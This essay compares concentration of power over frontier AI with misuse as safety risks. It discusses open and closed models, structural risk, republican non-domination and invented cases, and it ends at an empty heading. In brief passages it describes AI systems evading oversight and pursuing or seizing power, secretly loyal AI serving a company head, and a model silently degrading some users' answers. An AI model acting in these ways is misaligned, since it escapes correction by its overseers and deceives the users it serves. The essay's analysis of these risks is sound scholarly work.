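# Concentration of power over frontier AI as a safety risk, compared with misuse

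## Background: misuse, power and the frontier of AI

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about how widely to share the most capable systems. One side focuses on misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. It argues that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would misuse a strong enough system, so only a few trusted parties should have one. The other side argues that whoever decides who may build and use the strongest AI has power over everybody else, so a safety policy that leaves this decision to a handful of companies is itself dangerous. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a post on a personal blog, pgasawa describes two such camps and calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. The post also complains that when outside evaluators examine a model, the company that built it still decides who gets access, what they may examine and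 how much the public learns.

### What a frontier model is, and what it means to have one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the set of frontier models changes from month to month. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both made by American companies, among the new releases. He reported that the two models tied on one capability index and were three points apart on another.

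Such a model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These weights start out random and are set by training. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After months of training with trillions of words, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the network can write, program and answer questions. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves, rewarding it for solving problems and teaching it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

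Neural networks improve fairly regularly as their size, data and computation increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. From this pattern, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) draws the political conclusion that the few parties able to pay for AI systems may end up with all the economic value. It contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were getting smaller and spreading out, with AI systems, which are getting bigger and sit in ever larger data centres. Very few organisations have training access, meaning the chips, electrical power, money, data and staff needed to build a frontier model.

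All that spending on training produces a file of model weights. The file fits on a few storage drives, and anyone who has it can copy it cheaply. Most disputes about access stem from this gap between the cost of making the weights and the cost of copying them.

A developer may publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that people can download, run on their own or rented machines, and train further. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back, and a user with modest skill can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI released a couple of open-weight models in 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed, and Anthropic had released none as of August 2026.

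Companies offer closed models to the public as a service. Customers type into a website or connect their own software to the company's computers, and they receive only the model's answers. Because every request passes through its machines, the company can keep records, block certain topics, close an account or change the model overnight. Use access is the permission and means to run a model that someone else has built, and the owner of a closed model can withdraw it at any moment.

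Commercial models have several layers of protection: refusals trained into the weights, separate programs (classifiers) that scan requests and replies for things like weapons instructions, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. A developer can switch some of these off for chosen users, such as security researchers, who may need to write an attack to test a defence. Two people can therefore both truthfully say they have access to the same model while one of them has a far more dangerous tool. A restricted release is one in which a developer or a government limits a model, or its full capabilities, to approved users.

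### The misuse view

The argument for restricting access to AI predates today's frontier models. In 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered threats to digital, physical and political security. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were harder to trace. They wanted researchers to explore responses that included risk assessment before publication and central licensing of access. A closed model offered through a company's service is roughly a form of central licensing.

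Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its most general form a year later in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration was a counterfactual about nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that are hard to make. If a nuclear explosion had needed only some glass, some metal and a source of electricity, millions of people could have caused one, and a few of them would have. Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are weak and those able to act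 have a very wide range of motives. The remedies he considered included pervasive surveillance and much stronger global government. He acknowledged that these bring a risk of despotism, so one of the founding texts of the misuse view also raised the worry about concentrated power.

Suppose n people hold a dangerous capability and each has an independent probability p of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with ten thousand holders and more than 99.9 per cent with ten million. These figures are invented, but they show why people who worry about misuse care so much about how many people hold the capability, even if almost all the holders are decent.

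The usual policies follow from the same expression. Limiting the number of holders lowers n, vetting users lowers p, and keeping weights and methods secret stops n from growing again through theft or imitation.

In late June, Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House had told OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 model because of cyber risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim was glad that the government was acting at all, but noted that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

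Fears of misuse can also turn out wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by present standards, and released them in stages over the year. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls this "a misplaced worry". In the same text he expects that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, so he evidently does not think one false alarm makes later fears unfounded. GPT-2 is evidence that developers misjudge a new model's effects, and they could underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

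However, the arithmetic treats every holder as equally able to do harm, no matter how many others have the same capability. A company that shares a capability with ten million people has no great advantage over them. If only five organisations have it, each can do things that almost nobody else can match or resist. The chance that a given holder turns to harm, p, does not measure how much harm that holder could do unopposed.

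### Konwinski's objection

In his mid-2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski grants that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and he finds the instinct to centralise access reasonable. But he objects that hardly anyone examines that instinct. He thinks a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who works at the frontier, which lines of research are permissible and what the rest of society gets to see.

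He compares AI to railways, oil, electricity and the internet, each of which changed who could take part in economic life and who accumulated power. He therefore asks who gets access to AI, who gets to build it, who gets to participate, and who gets to decide. In practice, people can have some of these without the others. A student with a subscription has access but cannot build, participate or decide. A university group with an open-weight model can participate in research, but it could not build a frontier model and has no say in what the large companies release.

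Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade the answers given to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Researchers protested that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and it reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's presumption: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." The episode is strong evidence of what the owner of a service can do to its customers without their knowledge. It bears less directly on the misuse view because, by his account, the users were competitors, and someone could condemn what Anthropic did to them and still want it to withhold help with pathogens.

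He also doesn't accuse anybody of planning the outcome. The total cost of training a new version of a frontier model runs into the billions, computing power on that scale is scarce, and many of the most talented researchers have gathered in the few places that have it. He writes that universities that produced much of the underlying science are essentially unable to access state-of-the-art systems. That is too strong if he means using the systems, since professors can generally buy the same access as other customers. It is much more plausible if he means access to the weights and to the computing power needed to train anything comparable.

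He contrasts this drift with the early internet. Telecommunications and computing incumbents had strong incentives to close the network, but it stayed open because of the choices Vint Cerf made about the protocols that let networks communicate and Tim Berners-Lee made about the web. The example is a fair argument that concentration is not inevitable, but a weaker guide to risk. A network protocol moves data between computers and does not itself teach anyone to make a weapon, so Cerf and Berners-Lee never had to ask whether releasing their work would do that, a question developers now face before publishing model weights.

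Konwinski believes that safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, though he does not ask for openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution that would give independent researchers near-frontier models and computing power. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. He does not say whom it would admit or how it would keep a dangerous model from leaking, and both questions matter for preventing misuse.

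Konwinski has a stake in the answer. He came to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 for a doctorate and worked there on the research that led to Apache Spark, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data. He went on to co-found Databricks, which grew out of Spark, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, Konwinski (2025) announced the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science researchers, with $100 million of his own money. He also co-founded a for-profit venture fund, which led a $12 million investment in a start-up building infrastructure for AI agents, according to TechCrunch's *Databricks, Perplexity co-founder pledges $100M on new fund for AI researchers*. Researchers and start-ups of this sort lose most if the frontier closes. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports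 that he described the likely future as "feudalism with better branding", in which two or three companies own the resource and everyone else rents it. The companies on the other side have interests too, since a rule that keeps dangerous models in few hands also keeps out competitors.

The worry has spread well beyond advocates of open research. In August 2026 Altman, whose own company is among the most likely to hold such power, told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, Wheatley reported. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told The Economist that history will be "stunned" by how much power Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei hold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*.

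Gates and Altman propose different remedies. Gates wants governments to assert authority over the companies. Altman, in *Our principles*, wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" and have democratic processes settle the key decisions. Distributing a product widely lets more people use AI but doesn't change who can train it, so Altman's proposal depends heavily on those democratic processes, which he does not describe.

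### Loss of control

Misuse and concentration of power both involve an AI system that obeys its operator, whether that is a terrorist or a monopolist. In loss of control, the system acts against the people who run it, for instance by evading their oversight or pursuing aims that nobody gave it.

The distinction affects which remedies would help. Much technical safety research goes into alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Successful alignment would reduce the danger of losing control of these systems, but it would not determine whose intentions they follow. A perfectly obedient system might suit a would-be ruler better than human subordinates, who sometimes refuse orders.

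Leading figures in the industry categorize the risks of AI differently. Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman named two ways AI progress could go very badly: humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between them, and did not list misuse by outsiders. Gates told NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that there is an "issue of control", in which he included both AI in the hands of bad people and AI out of human hands altogether. He listed biosecurity and cybersecurity separately. Windows on Theory goes further and describes power concentrating in a few entities "or the AI itself". That wording is apt because a company that relies on its AI systems for every decision may no longer know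 whether it or the AI is in charge. But it also combines two problems that require different work, how to constrain owners and how to constrain machines.

Altman thinks that fear of AI's dangers can lead to concentration of power. In the August interview he described people so nervous about AI escaping human control that they would give up a good deal of liberty for safety, and so hand control to a few. Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei, a competitor of Altman's who favours more government regulation and had warned in June about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands. NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very* reports that three weeks after the interview, Altman himself defended slower and more closely monitored development as a worthwhile trade-off. In April he had also written that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of its users'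 empowerment for resilience.

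## Is concentration of power a kind of misuse?

Researchers disagree about how to classify the concentration of power over AI. Some count it as misuse by powerful people. Others call it a structural risk, one that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among actors rather than from a single malicious act or malfunction. A tradition in political philosophy holds that unchecked power over people wrongs them even if its holder never abuses it. The label matters in practice because people who see misuse will look for a bad actor to stop, but those who see a structural risk will expect anyone who replaces that actor to behave in much the same way.

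### Power, and how much is too much

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this to AI in their 2026 post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" extends the definition to an actor who meets no resistance, perhaps because nobody knows what he is doing or because his AI systems have persuaded people to want what he wants. Both definitions describe an actor's position, so a person can have power without using it.

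Concentration of power over AI means that a few people can get the outcomes they want from it, even when others resist, and without an effective check. A check might be a court, a rival firm, a board of directors or an electorate. It is effective only if it can stop or reverse a decision.

Stead and Hobbs call a scenario "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or control over what people know and believe. They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must also become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A junta that took one small country with AI-guided drones and fell two years later would not qualify, because it neither lasted nor disempowered most people. A software company whose founder grew enormously rich would not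 qualify either if everybody else kept their votes, jobs and legal rights.

They explain how AI might entrench tyranny more firmly than in the past. Rulers have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and on ordinary people as workers and soldiers. If obedient AI systems did all these jobs, rulers would no longer need either group.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also sets a high threshold. Its concern is that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. No single institution makes all those decisions today, so the profile treats even a successful seizure of one government as a step towards that outcome.

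A threshold this high is not much use as a warning, because nobody can confirm that an arrangement is irreversible until people have tried hard to reverse it and failed. The definition describes the catastrophe clearly, but anyone who wants to prevent it has to act on weaker signs.

### What can be concentrated

People who argue about concentration often mean different things by it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* makes this complaint and separates developing the strongest models, providing AI services, and controlling what AI systems do. Each can vary independently. If one company trained a model and licensed it to hundreds of firms that ran it on their own machines, development would be concentrated but provision would not. Two people could then disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right, because one means development and the other means provision.

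The author thought that development was already becoming concentrated and services were consolidating, but that control was more diffuse because a great many users decide what tasks the systems perform. That seems to overstate how diffuse control is. A user of a closed model chooses the task, but the company decides what the model will refuse, which customers get its full abilities and whose interests it favours when interests conflict. When Anthropic had a policy of silently degrading answers to apparent competitors, those users still chose their own tasks. Deciding how a system is disposed to behave is a different kind of control from directing it, and a few people can keep that control over a closed model even when millions direct it.

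At least four things can be concentrated: training access, use access, control over how deployed systems behave, and the research agenda, meaning which questions get money, computing power and staff. The post's three dimensions leave out the research agenda. A government could force a company to license its best model to anyone without affecting what the company's researchers study next.

The author also applies the distinction to loss of control. A common fear is that all the world's powerful AI systems might act together as a single agent whose aims conflict with ours. The author finds this less plausible if many users direct their systems towards different ends, even if only a few companies train the models. That is reasonable if users determine their systems' aims, but it is less reassuring if all the systems are copies of one model, because every copy would share any hidden disposition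 from training.

### Inequality and market power

Experts often rate concentration and inequality together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds to refine expert opinion, with 272 participants. One of its categories is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which the paper describes as leading to greater inequality in society. We can't tell from a high severity score alone whether the expert who gave it feared dictatorship, poverty or both.

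Wealth can be very unequal while much of the power to make decisions remains distributed. According to 80,000 Hours, the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Yet it also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

A ruler with total control might instead pay everyone a generous income. Commenters debated this under *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes on the online forum LessWrong. One pointed out that Norway did not become noticeably more authoritarian when it grew rich on oil. He guessed that it would remain a democracy and share the money even if natural resources made up 95 per cent of its economy. Norway is a single case, as he admitted, and its oil income is nowhere near that share. Another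 commenter thought that democracy exists mainly because states need people to work and fight, and that once machines did both, nobody with the power to fund a universal income would have a reason to. The two disagreed about whether recipients would have the power to insist on being paid.

Market power is narrower still. A firm has it when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to rivals. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes monopolistic markets as one possible result of AI, if the technology brings increasing returns to scale and so favours big companies. But an ordinary monopolist still has to obey courts and pay taxes. Conversely, a head of state could buy AI systems in a competitive market and use them to crush all opposition.

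The two overlap when governments come to depend on a supplier. Stead and Hobbs suggest that whoever controls indispensable computing power or models might dictate terms to the public authorities meant to regulate them. Market shares are therefore useful evidence of where power might collect, but they don't measure it directly because they don't show whether a court or legislature could overrule the leading firm.

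### Misuse from the top down

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the most cited attempt to class concentration of power as misuse. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, and covers concentration of power in the chapter on malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda.

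*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* presents concentration of power as a danger that could arise from remedies for other kinds of malicious use. A government that fears terrorists with AI might respond with intense surveillance and keep the strongest systems in the hands of a trusted minority. The paper warns that this could become an overcorrection and lead to a totalitarian regime that AI makes very hard to remove. It calls that outcome "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. On its account, both involve somebody using AI to do harm, whether a cult with a pathogen or a government with a secret police force.

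Classifying concentration of power as misuse has a good deal in its favour. Particular people carry out a coup, and calling it structural can sound like an excuse. The classification also fits how the technology behaves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes misuse as a case in which the system may follow its instructions perfectly while the user supplies the harmful objective. That description is not limited to users who are poor, foreign or outside the law. If a chemist who asks an AI for a nerve agent is misusing it, so is a president who asks for a list of opponents to arrest.

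Hendrycks and colleagues define malicious use as intentional use to cause harm, but some of their examples of concentration of power don't meet that definition. They worry that corporations will use AI to get customers to spend more than is good for them, which a company may do purely for profit. They also worry that AI systems could lock in the moral views of their time and stop people from discovering that those views were mistaken. The builders of such a system might sincerely hold those views and, like everyone around them, not see what is wrong with them.

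The chapter's remedies are also lopsided. It proposes biosecurity measures, restricted access, technical research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers. Restricted access includes checking customers' identities and offering dangerous capabilities only through a company's cloud service, which requires a gatekeeper others can trust. Liability does bear on the companies, but nothing on the list would do much to restrain a government. Hendrycks and colleagues see the difficulty and ask for a balance in how access and surveillance powers are distributed. Their ideal is a democratically accountable body under strong checks, but their specific proposals include little about how to build one.

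### A risk without a culprit

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, thought that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents focuses on the last step before a harm. In their view, it leads analysts to look for a person who misused the technology or a system that malfunctioned, and to propose measures aimed at that person or system.

Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can cause harm by changing the choices people face.

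Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a test for such cases, which is whether the level of risk would change if one agent behaved differently. They suggest that in many situations it would stay basically the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Applied to AI, the test is whether the risk would change if the head of a leading company resigned tomorrow. If a successor would face the same investors and rivals and inherit the same unchecked authority, replacing the person would achieve little.

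Existing pressures also influence decisions about AI. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators had first blamed the vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the pressure on the engineers was part of the cause and that better engineers alone would not have removed it.

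Later classifications have taken up this approach. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It places power concentration among the systemic risks, which it describes as possible even if no single AI system behaves badly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives military, economic and political power a separate category within systemic risk. This placement is weak evidence about where concentration belongs, though, because the taxonomy is meant only to record how the academic literature describes the risks, and it also classes loss of control as systemic.

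Structural accounts explain well how power could drift towards a few companies without anybody planning it, which the misuse account does poorly, but they are much less convincing about a conspiracy. For example, if a general orders AI-controlled weapons to surround a parliament, a change in one agent's behaviour would matter a great deal.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* sets out a two-by-two grid that shows how much of the territory each label covers. One axis runs from humans to AI systems as the eventual holders of power. The other runs from deliberate power-seeking to what the author calls emergent dynamics, in which nobody consciously plans the outcome. Pairing the ends of the axes gives four cases:

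| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody or something seeks it** | A cabal of politicians dismantles a democracy over ten years | AI systems with aims of their own take over |
| **Nobody plans it** | Competition leaves a few owners far ahead of everyone else | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back |

The ten-year plan is the author's example, and the other three entries illustrate the same idea. Only the top left cell fits the category of misuse. The bottom row is structural risk, and AI systems that seize power belong under loss of control. The author also warns against applying these categories too strictly. Most real scenarios would probably involve both planning and drift, and human power can gradually become AI power.

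The author ultimately prefers a different frame, partly because this one puts most AI risk in a single category. Another reason is that power may shift without concentrating. If many AI systems with different aims displaced humanity, people would lose power even though no small group had gained it.

*New 80k problem profile* reports no consensus on any of this among people who work on the problem. Some worry only about one person or a handful in charge, while others also worry about several thousand people with unchecked power. Some fear ambitious individuals, and others fear economic forces that would favour a few people whether or not they wanted to rule. Among those who fear deliberate seizures of power, some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

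### Power that nobody abuses

The misuse and structural accounts both concern harm that somebody suffers later. In republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, there is a wrong in the relationship itself. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this tradition in the late twentieth century. In their view, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them.

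The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that others don't interfere, this slave would be fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that he would even become freer as he learned to humour his master and so avoided trouble. Republicans find this absurd, because the slave is unfree as long as his master may treat him however he likes, even if the master leaves him alone.

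In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit develops the argument from Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as a row of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if he never shuts one, anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control.

Pettit defined this position precisely in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), where he held that someone dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Capacity, impunity and the ability to interfere at will all matter. A thief who might rob a passer-by but would probably go to prison for it lacks impunity, and a regulator that may act only on published grounds cannot interfere at will.

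A hypothetical small firm runs its product entirely on one company's closed model. The supplier has never interfered with the firm or treated it badly, but it could close the firm's account tomorrow without having to explain why. The founder therefore avoids criticising the supplier in public or building anything that might compete with it, so the firm's choices follow what the founder thinks the supplier wants. Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic's presumption is much easier to understand in these terms.

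The answer then depends largely on what makes power uncontrolled, or "arbitrary" in the older vocabulary. Republican theorists have two main views. On the procedural view, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it even when circumstances change. On the democratic view, the people subject to power must control it, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her without dominating her because he is following her instructions.

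A company that publishes a usage policy and can rewrite it overnight fails both tests. If a statute fixed the terms and let customers appeal to a court, the company would largely pass the procedural test. It would pass the democratic test only if the people affected had a real share in making the statute. The *Republicanism* entry also mentions reducing the weaker side's dependence as a way to lessen domination. A customer who can move to an equally good rival in an afternoon is much less vulnerable to a supplier's arbitrary decisions.

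*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the theory to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring browses in private mode so that targeted advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him, and he has no way to hold the algorithm's owners to account. This is a rather slight case of unfreedom, and Hamilton's evidence concerns advertising and social media, not frontier models. He also argues that even strong states struggle to hold the companies to account, because the companies work across borders and innovate faster than legislators can respond. That argument carries over more easily to frontier AI.

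Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated government could reduce domination. They reason that an algorithm has no will of its own, is never hungry or proud, and can remove officials' discretion in applying the law. But they require that citizens have equal influence over the people behind the algorithm, so that it doesn't just transmit its creators' will. That condition is hard to meet if a few companies train the systems and nobody outside can inspect them properly.

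### Five invented cases

The accounts differ on who the harmful actor is, whether the harm requires bad intent, whether user-level safeguards (refusals, classifiers and account checks aimed at a company's customers) would help, and whether any harm exists before somebody commits a harmful act.

| Case | Harmful actor | Is bad intent needed? | Do user-level safeguards help? | Harm before any harmful act? |
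|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist steals a model to design a weapon | An outsider | Yes | Very little, since he runs the weights himself | No, only danger |
| A company head has AI systems that are secretly loyal to him | An insider who controls the systems | Yes | No | Yes, if domination is a harm |
| An elected leader orders mass surveillance with AI | The state, perhaps within the law | No | Only if the supplier can refuse the state | Yes, if domination is a harm and nobody could block the order |
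| A benevolent monopolist serves everybody well | Nobody so far | No | No | Yes, if domination is a harm |
| One supplier's honest error spreads to all its customers | Nobody, or a careless supplier | No | No | No, only shared exposure |

User-level safeguards restrain people who reach a model through somebody else's service. They can't stop the company head, whose systems carry a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve him that he had trained into them. But they also hardly affect the terrorist once he has the weights, and his is plainly a case of misuse. So the safeguards' failure to stop the company head doesn't by itself prove that he poses a different kind of risk.

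The remedies do differ, because better security would have stopped the terrorist's theft, but the company head already has legitimate access. 80,000 Hours thinks alignment audits and internal information security could help prevent people from training AI to serve their own interests. Both would have to constrain the company's leaders, including those who pay for the measures.

The elected leader is the hardest case to classify. She may believe that surveillance will save lives, and a majority may agree with her. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this top-down misuse, but that assumes the surveillance is wrong, which is a political question. The republican asks whether courts, legislators or voters could still stop her. Surveillance can weaken those checks, because opponents find it harder to organise when the government reads their messages. A supplier that refused to serve her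 would be a check of a sort, but a private company would then have overruled an elected government, and the uncontrolled power would lie with the company instead.

The case of the benevolent monopolist involves neither misuse nor any bad result. Someone who cares only about outcomes could say that it just needs watching. Pettit would say that the customers already live at the monopolist's discretion. Stead and Hobbs take the opposite view, that power derived from AI causes harm only when it is exercised to the detriment of others.

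The honest error involves concentration without much power. Weber's definition of power concerns an actor who carries out his will, and nobody wills a software fault. The fault is dangerous because everybody relies on the same source. Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one hospital is hit a year, whether the systems are independent or all the hospitals share one. With independent systems, more than five hospitals would be hit in the same year less than once in a thousand years. With a shared system, all hundred would be hit together about once in a hundred years, with no failures in the other years.

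These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Sienicki and Sienicki show that if losses simply add up, the expected total is the sum of the expected individual losses, no matter how those losses depend on one another, but dependence changes the chance of many severe losses at once. They add that losses may grow when systems interact, as they would if no hospital could take another's patients. However, a single large supplier might make fewer mistakes than a hundred small ones, and its engineers could repair every copy at once.

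Blame for such an error is a separate question. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. By that standard, a supplier that skipped its tests caused an accident, and the structural part is that every hospital chose to buy from the same company.

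Misuse therefore covers only some cases of concentrated power. It describes the company head well and, on some political views, the elected leader. It does not describe the monopolist or the honest error, where nobody sets out to do harm, so calling all concentration misuse would hide those cases. Calling it all structural would also be a mistake, because that would excuse the conspirator.

### Is it a risk or only a risk factor?

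The most serious objection to treating concentration of power as a risk in its own right is that concentration harms nobody directly. It makes tyranny, war or reckless deployment more likely, as high blood pressure makes a stroke more likely. On this view, researchers should treat concentration as a risk factor and count only the eventual harms. Otherwise they will count the same catastrophe twice, once as a tyranny and once as the concentration that led to it.

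*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) traces how AI's influence on power dynamics could alter existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) from sources that other researchers had already identified. *Resilience via fragmented power* gives concentration a much larger role. It argues that concentrated power enables existential risks in general, since they come mainly from enormous destructive power in the hands of individuals or small groups.

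That argument reverses the section's question by treating misuse as a kind of concentrated power, with a terrorist who has a pathogen as an example. This makes "concentration of power" too broad to be useful. A terrorist who can kill a million people still cannot tax a population, govern it or decide what it reads, and stopping him would take different measures from constraining a government.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the objection more carefully in their October 2026 paper. They accept that AI could give a small number of organisations disproportionate economic or political authority, and that wide diffusion isn't automatically safe, but they insist that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They say anyone who claims that it leads to either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a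 fair demand, and much of the writing on the subject doesn't meet it. Someone who shows that three companies lead the field, for example, would still need to show that any of them could escape the law.

Part of the dispute is about the word "risk", which, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes, people use for the cause of an unwanted event as well as for its probability. If a cause counts as a risk, concentration of power can be one simply by leading to harm. But this definition doesn't settle whether concentration is bad for any reason beyond its effects.

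Philosophers have had nearly the same argument about freedom. Critics of Pettit, in an argument that perhaps goes back to William Paley in 1785, say that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. On this view, a master matters because he makes a beating more likely. Pettit replies that someone can be secure in more than one way. A slave with an exceptionally kind master may be very unlikely to be beaten, but the master's kindness doesn't reduce his power over the slave, which is what republicans want to do.

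The same reply partly works for AI. Imagine two worlds in which everyone has the same income, health and safety for the next century. In one, these depend on the goodwill of a single company's owner, whom nobody can remove. Someone who is indifferent between the two worlds should regard concentration only as a risk factor. Someone who would pay even a little to live in the world without this dependence thinks the dependence is itself a loss. Most people would probably pay something, though some of them may do so only because they doubt the goodwill would last, which is again a concern about risk.

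The reply becomes stronger as concentration becomes more extreme. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent human disempowerment as one of three possible endpoints of catastrophe, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They define it as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its long-term future and of any realistic way to regain it, and they allow that people might survive and prosper in that condition. If a few people or companies permanently made all the important decisions, almost everyone else would have lost this kind of influence, even if the decisions were good. Concentration would then be a large part of the harm itself. A leading company's present advantage is nowhere near that extreme, and "risk factor" fairly describes most of the danger it poses.

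The republican argument also has limits, because domination is neither always bad nor the only thing that matters. Parents have wide discretion over small children, and few people think that a good family should abolish it. Most people would hate to live in a community that regulated every detail of their lives, even if its rules were known and properly controlled. Pettit's theory does not specify how much loss of freedom a lower chance of a pandemic would justify.

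Writers on AI have done little to explain why concentration of power would be bad in itself. *New 80k problem profile* relies mainly on common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which it calls "very woolly". It also mentions arguments that concentration might be acceptable, such as that only a dominant actor could stop AI systems from taking over. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce terrorism. A risk factor can therefore increase some dangers while reducing others. People who see concentration only as a risk factor should accept more of it whenever it lowers the total danger. Those who agree with Pettit may sometimes make the same choice, but they will count the lost independence as a harm.

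## How far AI safety practice is organised around misuse

People who worry about concentrated power often complain that AI safety is mostly about misuse. This complaint can be checked against the published lists of risks that companies and governments intend to manage. Companies call theirs safety frameworks. Each one sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for in a new model, how it tests for them, and what protections it needs before it continues training or releases the model.

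### What the companies track

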